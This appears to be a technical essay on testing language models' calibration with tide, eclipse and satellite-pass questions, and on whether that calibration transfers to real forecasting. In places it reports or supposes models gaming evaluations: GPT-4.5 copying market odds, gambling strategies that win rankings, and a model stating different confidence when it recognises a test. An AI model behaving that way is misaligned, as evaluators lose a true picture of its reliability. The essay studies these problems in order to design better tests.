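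Averaging repeated answers causes the same trouble. If a model answers 06:05 once and 18:30 the next time, the ordinary average is about 12:17, which is close to low tide. The tester should instead turn each time *t*, in minutes, into an angle:

θ = 360° × t / 745

Both answers then become 176.4 degrees. When the angles differ, the tester averages their sines and cosines and converts the resulting direction back to a time. Satellite answers need similar care, because a model's answer can match the right part of the orbit but be off by a whole orbit.

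### How the tolerance changes the result

A stated probability has no meaning without a tolerance, the largest error that still counts as correct. If a model's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 minutes, and it states 80% confidence whatever the tolerance, its confidence will be too high for narrow tolerances and too low for wide ones.

| Tolerance | Answers that count as right | Apparent fault |
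|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 50% | Overconfident by 30 points |
| 30 minutes | 95% | Underconfident by 15 points |
| 60 minutes | Over 99.9% | Underconfident by 20 points |

The prompt has to state the tolerance, and the tolerance has to stay fixed, because a tester who picked it after seeing the answers could get almost any result. Asking about several tolerances in separate conversations is a useful check, because a model that understands the question should become more confident as the tolerance widens. If the prompt asks for an interval instead, the tester doesn't have to choose a tolerance, since the model sets the width.

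Mistakes in the answer key do similar damage. When Meyer and colleagues checked every answer their program had marked wrong, they found that four of DeepSeek's and three of Sonnet's were right. After these corrections and the removal of one disputed question, accuracy rose from 86% to 90.9% for DeepSeek and from 88% to 91.9% for Sonnet. They didn't check the answers marked right, so their audit could only make the models look better. A fairer audit would also check a random sample of those answers.

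### Sampling error and shared mistakes

Even a perfectly calibrated model will show gaps between confidence and accuracy by chance. If the answers in a bin have a probability *p* of being right, the standard error of the bin's accuracy is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

For 50 answers at 80% confidence, the standard error of the accuracy is √(0.16 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. A perfectly calibrated model would get between about 69% and 91% of them right in 95% of tests, so an accuracy of 70% is only weak evidence of overconfidence. The tester would need about 680 answers to narrow that range to 3 points either side of 80%.

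Chance gaps between confidence and accuracy also inflate the expected calibration error (ECE), because gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. If every bin held 50 answers at about 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.045 on average.

These figures are valid only if each answer is right or wrong independently of the others, which is often not the case for this subject. A model that puts Boston's tides an hour too early will be wrong about Boston on every date. A bad drag value in one element set will shift every pass the model computes from it, and a poor estimate of Delta T will shift every eclipse prediction for the same period.

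Suppose a tester asks 20 questions about each of ten ports, and the correlation between results at the same port is 0.5. The formula for repeated answers also applies here:

200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 19

The 200 answers are worth about 19 independent ones. At 80% accuracy, the standard error is 9.2 points instead of 2.8.

The tester usually doesn't know the correlation, but can allow for it by resampling whole groups, a method called the *cluster bootstrap*:

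1. Draw ten ports at random from the ten in the test, allowing repeats.
2. Take all the answers for each port drawn, and take them twice if the port came up twice.
3. Calculate the ECE, coverage or any other score from these answers.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Kumaran and colleagues grouped by question when they used this method, because they had tested each question under several conditions. For satellites, the group should be the element set, or the satellite if it has several element sets.

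Resampling can't make up for having too few groups, so with only ten ports the range itself is rough. Spreading the questions over more ports is better. With the same correlation, four questions about each of 50 ports give as much information as 80 independent answers, instead of 19.

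## Judging what a result says about forecasting

For someone who wants a model's odds on an election, an oil price or a war, the model's calibration on tides is useful only if it predicts calibration on those questions. Nobody appears to have tested whether it does for computable events, and the evidence from other subjects is mixed.

### Arguments about transfer

A calibration result on tides could carry over to election forecasts because a model may report confidence the same way on every subject. The same training taught it to give percentages for both. If that training rewarded answers that sounded sure, the percentages will probably be too high in both cases.

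*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) gives this idea some support. The researchers trained models to forecast events and found that calibration also improved on factual questions and two sets of harder reasoning questions, all answered without search. But the improvement carried over from forecasting to settled facts, and someone testing a model on computable events would need it to carry over in the other direction. The result also shows only that training in one area can improve calibration in another, not that a model's score in one predicts its score in the other.

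The argument against applying these results to forecasting is that the two kinds of question require different judgements. To decide how far to trust its tide time, a model has to assess whether it recalled the right constants and added correctly, and it can redo the sum. For an election, it has to weigh incomplete evidence and estimate how often such evidence misleads, and redoing a sum doesn't help with that.

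*Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. The researchers trained small programs to read confidence-related signals from a model's internal activity. The signals carried over between data sets that needed similar reasoning, but not reliably between factual recall, logic and mathematics. This is only indirect evidence about stated percentages, because a model could still express its confidence in the same way across tasks even if its internal signals differ.

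Wang and colleagues studied models' stated confidence, and their extra training stage also helped more in some areas than in others. With one training method, the rank correlation between a model's confidence and its accuracy across benchmarks rose from 0.619 to 0.976 in mathematics, but only from 0.548 to 0.643 in general reasoning.

Model size may also affect how well calibration transfers between tasks. In *The Magic Correlations* (2026), a model with 240 million parameters tended to be confident or unsure across all benchmarks, while the confidence of a model with a billion parameters varied more by task. Both models are tiny by current standards, but if the trend continues, transfer will be weakest in the larger models that people use.

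A general tendency to overstate probably does carry over, at least in part. Finer skills, such as knowing which polls to doubt, probably don't.

### Which forecasting problems computable events avoid

Even if results transfer imperfectly to forecasting, computable events would be attractive if tests on real forecasts were unreliable. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that many such tests are unreliable. They mainly criticize the *backtest*, in which a tester pretends that it is an earlier date and asks about events that have happened since.

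The choice of questions can give away the answers. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. If a tester in 2025 uses only settled questions and includes this one, the answer must be no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one data set and 10% in another had flaws like this. Questions written from news reports also give away answers, because news is mostly about things that happened. A small language model from 2021, trained on such questions but given no news, correctly answered up to 80% of questions with four options.

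Their remedy is to use only questions whose answer the tester could already confirm, whatever it turned out to be. Computable events meet that condition, but a careless selection can still reveal information about the answers. If a tester picks only satellites that have an element set six months later, a model can infer that none of them fell out of orbit. The tester should choose the satellites as of the start of those six months and keep the ones that later fell, for which the right answer is that there was no pass.

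Search engines are a second source of leaks because their date limits are unreliable. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and excluded everything after 2019, the results were full of American politics, although the date had no such association until the attack on the US Capitol in 2021. Eclipses and tides avoid this problem because no information needs to be hidden, but the problem remains for old satellite data.

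Knowledge cutoffs are uncertain as well. A version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 answered that it had no knowledge of a Biden–Xi meeting that year. When the prompt gave the cutoff as November, the model produced the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, since newspapers had discussed a November meeting in advance. Paleka and colleagues regard a model's release date as the only strict limit on how recent its information can be.

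Even with that limit, a model may have learned eclipse times from published tables, but it can't have learned the time of a satellite pass computed from an element set issued after the model's release.

Copying is harder to avoid. ForecastBench, an ongoing test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, gives some entrants the current odds from prediction markets, where people bet on events. In *How well can large language models predict the future?*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the odds in its prompt. The model submitted the exact market figure on 26 of 122 questions.

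A model can copy eclipse and tide predictions from published almanacs, just as it can copy forecasts from prediction markets. Copying from an almanac does less damage to a calibration test, because the model still has to supply its own confidence. A tide table lists times without probabilities, whereas a market price is already a probability, so a model that copies it also copies the market's calibration.

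Paleka and colleagues suggest giving every model the market's odds and measuring how much each improves on them. No model can improve on a correct almanac, but a tester could instead give the models a crude estimate, such as an eclipse's date and time predicted from the average Saros, and measure how much each improves on that.

The last problem is that rankings can reward gambling. In one of the paper's examples, a hidden coin decides whether all later flips have a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. An honest forecaster gives heads 50% every time. One gambler always says 67%, and another always says 33%. Their expected logarithmic scores per flip are below (closer to zero is better).

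| Forecaster | If the coin favours heads | If it favours tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 67% | −0.64 | −0.87 | −0.75 |
| Always says 33% | −0.87 | −0.64 | −0.75 |
| Always says 50% | −0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The honest forecaster has the best average but, over many flips, almost never wins. An election can act like the hidden coin, because its result affects many other questions about the following year.

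A model that is unsure of Boston's tidal delay can guess one value and use it for every Boston question. Using many ports makes such a guess less likely to improve the model's overall score. Unlike eclipses, satellite passes months ahead depend on chance events that affect many outcomes together, since one solar storm shifts many satellites at once. The tester should therefore spread satellite questions over several separate periods.

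Paleka and colleagues concede they have no proof that these flaws inflated anyone's results. They mostly show that shortcuts exist, and GPT-4.5's copying shows that at least one model used one.

### How well calibrated models are on uncertain events

*What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter model that its developer had trained to forecast. The model had to name an outcome and give the probability that its answer was right. These probabilities were nearly accurate below 50% but much too high above that. Answers to which the model gave a probability of about 93% were right 70% of the time, and those it put at about 75% were right 44% of the time.

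The researchers also trained a *probe*, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity to estimate whether its answer is right. The probe's expected calibration error was 0.044, against 0.093 for the model's stated confidence. Both separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well (AUROC 0.756 and 0.758), so the stated confidence held about as much information about correctness as the probe's estimates, but its values matched actual accuracy less closely.

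The comparison gives the probe an advantage, because the researchers fitted it to questions with known outcomes but left the stated percentages uncorrected. They repeated the test on competition mathematics, where the answers are computable, and also corrected the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration. The corrected confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143, but the probe was still better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The researchers trained a new probe for the mathematics questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a single internal signal works for both subjects.

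They also found that a larger version of the forecasting model stated almost the same confidence whether it reasoned first or answered immediately, and that reasoning raised its accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. Writing out the steps should raise accuracy far more on a tide calculation, so a simple check is to repeat the comparison with tide questions. If a model's confidence still didn't rise, it would not reflect the benefit of reasoning.

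*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five models on 300 yes/no questions from the American prediction market Kalshi. All the questions closed after the models' stated cutoffs.

| Model | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Wrong when over 90% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.8% | 69.3% | 4.5 points | 20.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73.7% | 64.3% | 9.4 points | 14.7% |
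| Kimi-K2 | 79.4% | 67.1% | 12.3 points | 31.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.1% | 65.3% | 14.8 points | 27.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81.7% | 65.7% | 16.0 points | 32.4% |

Nel's headline figures are less trustworthy than these. Nel reports a calibration error of 0.395 for GPT-5.2 and concludes that longer reasoning harms calibration. The prompt asked for the probability that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 apparently gave its confidence in whichever answer it had chosen. It gave a figure above 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, yet answered "yes" on only 69. The scoring therefore treated a confident, correct "no" as a serious error. GPT-5.2 was no worse than Qwen3-235B when measured by the gap in the table.

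Newer models did better on football. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026), seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, estimated the chances of a win, draw or loss before each of the 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. The probabilities broadly matched the results, with no consistent bias. The models also rated their overall confidence in each forecast. The favoured outcome happened in 49.8% of matches in the lowest confidence group and 73.1% in the highest.

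With 104 matches, a bias of several points could easily go unnoticed. The researchers also averaged the seven models' probabilities before checking calibration, which could hide errors in opposite directions. This matters less because the models' forecasts were nearly identical, with an average correlation of 0.943.

Differences in difficulty may explain part of the contrast between these studies. Sarfati and colleagues tested a model on questions with no list of options, and it was right only about 37% of the time. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), a preregistered study of 11 models, found that models were overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. A tester could therefore make the same model look overconfident or underconfident about tides by changing the lead time, which changes how hard the questions are.

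### Where ForecastBench stands

In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that entries from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions. Cassi's system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison relies on extrapolation. The institute planned to collect new human forecasts in autumn 2026.

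In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) compared the entrants with the market prices they had received. By 11 August, 442 of the 527 forecasters had done worse than the price, and none had demonstrably beaten it. The superforecasters hadn't either, so this doesn't undermine claims of parity with them. But it does mean a system could score very well on the market questions mainly by copying the prices.

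A separate contest run by the forecasting site Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the gap was 20 points.

How far this skill extends is still unknown. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute found about a year earlier that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how a Democratic win would change the chance of a stock market crash. If skill didn't carry over from one kind of forecast to another, we shouldn't assume that skill on eclipse questions carries over to forecasting.

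### Objections to the method

Models that can run code will soon get near-perfect scores on eclipses and tides, if they don't already. A model that gets 990 of 1,000 questions right leaves only ten wrong answers, too few to show whether its confidence is lower when it is wrong. Testing models without code helps for now, but their closed-book accuracy is rising too. Satellite passes months ahead will remain a useful test the longest, because code can't supply the answer that far in advance. Predicting them is also closer to real forecasting than predicting other computable events.

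Developers can use a program that generates a million test questions to generate a million training examples as well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) keeps all 200 of its calibration questions private, but secrecy protects a generated test less because its questions all look alike. A better defence is to hold back a whole type of event, such as moonrise, and check whether calibration improves there too. If it improves there and on questions about elections, the developer has trained a better model, but if it improves only on the published types, the score is no longer much evidence of calibration on other questions.

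The objection that astronomy is a narrow subject applies to rival tests too. Of 6,402 ForecastBench questions that Paleka and colleagues counted, 3,220 came from one database of armed conflicts and followed two templates. They add that there is little evidence that scores on current forecasting benchmarks generalise. Still, a forecaster of wars has to weigh conflicting reports, which tide questions don't require, however many ports they cover.

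A model may also recognise that it is being tested. In a backtest this can reveal answers, as with the Queen's age, but it doesn't help the model work out when the tide turns at Barry. It could still change the stated confidence, if the model is more cautious in tests than in ordinary use. A tester can check by asking some questions as a user would: "I'm walking out to Sully Island tomorrow morning. When is low tide, and how sure are you?" If the model states higher confidence there than on the same question in exam format, the exam result makes it look better calibrated than it is in ordinary use. Finding no difference wouldn't rule out the effect, because the model might recognise the disguised question as a test too.

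### An experiment to measure transfer

The nearest existing design is ffrench-Constant's, which tested the same 15 models on both high-precision mathematics and unknowable questions. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated. But unknowable questions differ from questions about an election, because they give a model no evidence to weigh and the right response is to treat every option as equally likely.

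A direct test would run as follows:

1. Write 1,000 yes/no questions about computable events and 1,000 about elections, prices and conflicts that will be settled within a few months. Use the same form for both, such as "Will the first high tide at Boston on 9 March 2028 come before 10:00 GMT?"
2. Match the difficulty, using separate practice questions. Moving the time in a tide question closer to the true time makes it harder.
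3. Put both sets to every model with the same prompt and settings and no tools, before anyone knows the uncertain outcomes. Ask for the probability of "yes" each time.
4. For each model and each set, subtract accuracy from average confidence in the favoured answer.
5. Calculate the correlation between the two gaps across the models.

The gap in step 4 keeps its sign, so, unlike expected calibration error, it shows whether a model is too sure or too cautious.

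Small question sets would hide a real correlation. If *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the shares of the variation between models that are real rather than chance in the two sets, then:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(R₁ × R₂)

The gaps in Nel's study had a standard deviation of about 4.6 points across the five models. With 300 questions, chance would account for roughly a third of that variation, and a true correlation of 0.8 would be measured as about 0.5. With 1,000 questions in each set, the measured correlation would be about 0.7.

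The number of models also affects how precisely a correlation can be estimated. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) compared the confidence of 20 models across six benchmarks, although it measured discrimination rather than whether percentages match accuracy. With 20 models, a correlation of 0.5 would have a 95% confidence interval of 0.07 to 0.77, and with 40 models the interval would be 0.22 to 0.70. Models from the same developer are not independent, so the real intervals are wider.

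Stronger models might also be better calibrated at everything, which would produce a correlation without any shared habit of reporting confidence. The tester can allow for this with a *partial correlation*. Suppose the two gaps correlate at 0.6, and each correlates at 0.7 with a general measure of ability:

(0.6 − 0.7 × 0.7) / (1 − 0.7²) = 0.11 / 0.51 = 0.22

Most of the apparent transfer would then be a side effect of ability. A buyer who only wants to choose between models could still use the 0.6 figure.

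If models' calibration gaps on tides and elections were highly correlated, testers could use the tide results to rank models on elections, but they couldn't assume that a model's two gaps were the same size. For example, if every model's gap on elections were three times its gap on tides, the correlation would be perfect, but a model that was 5 points overconfident about tides would be 15 points overconfident about elections.

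If the correlation is low, a third set of questions could help explain why. Alexander describes how the Forecasting Research Institute uses *Freeciv*, a strategy game that researchers can replay many times from the same point to see how often each outcome occurs. Questions about the game involve chance but have known probabilities. A model that is calibrated on tides but not on *Freeciv* probably has trouble with chance itself. If it is calibrated on both but not on elections, it more likely has trouble weighing real-world evidence.

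Correlations can't show that one kind of calibration causes the other, so the tester should also train a copy of one model to state better-calibrated percentages on computable events, then test it on elections. *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2025) used a similar design with Llama 3.1 70B. It tested transfer to new subjects separately from transfer to new tasks, such as from rating one answer to comparing two. Using yes/no questions for both tides and elections would keep the task the same, so an unfamiliar format could not explain a failure to transfer.
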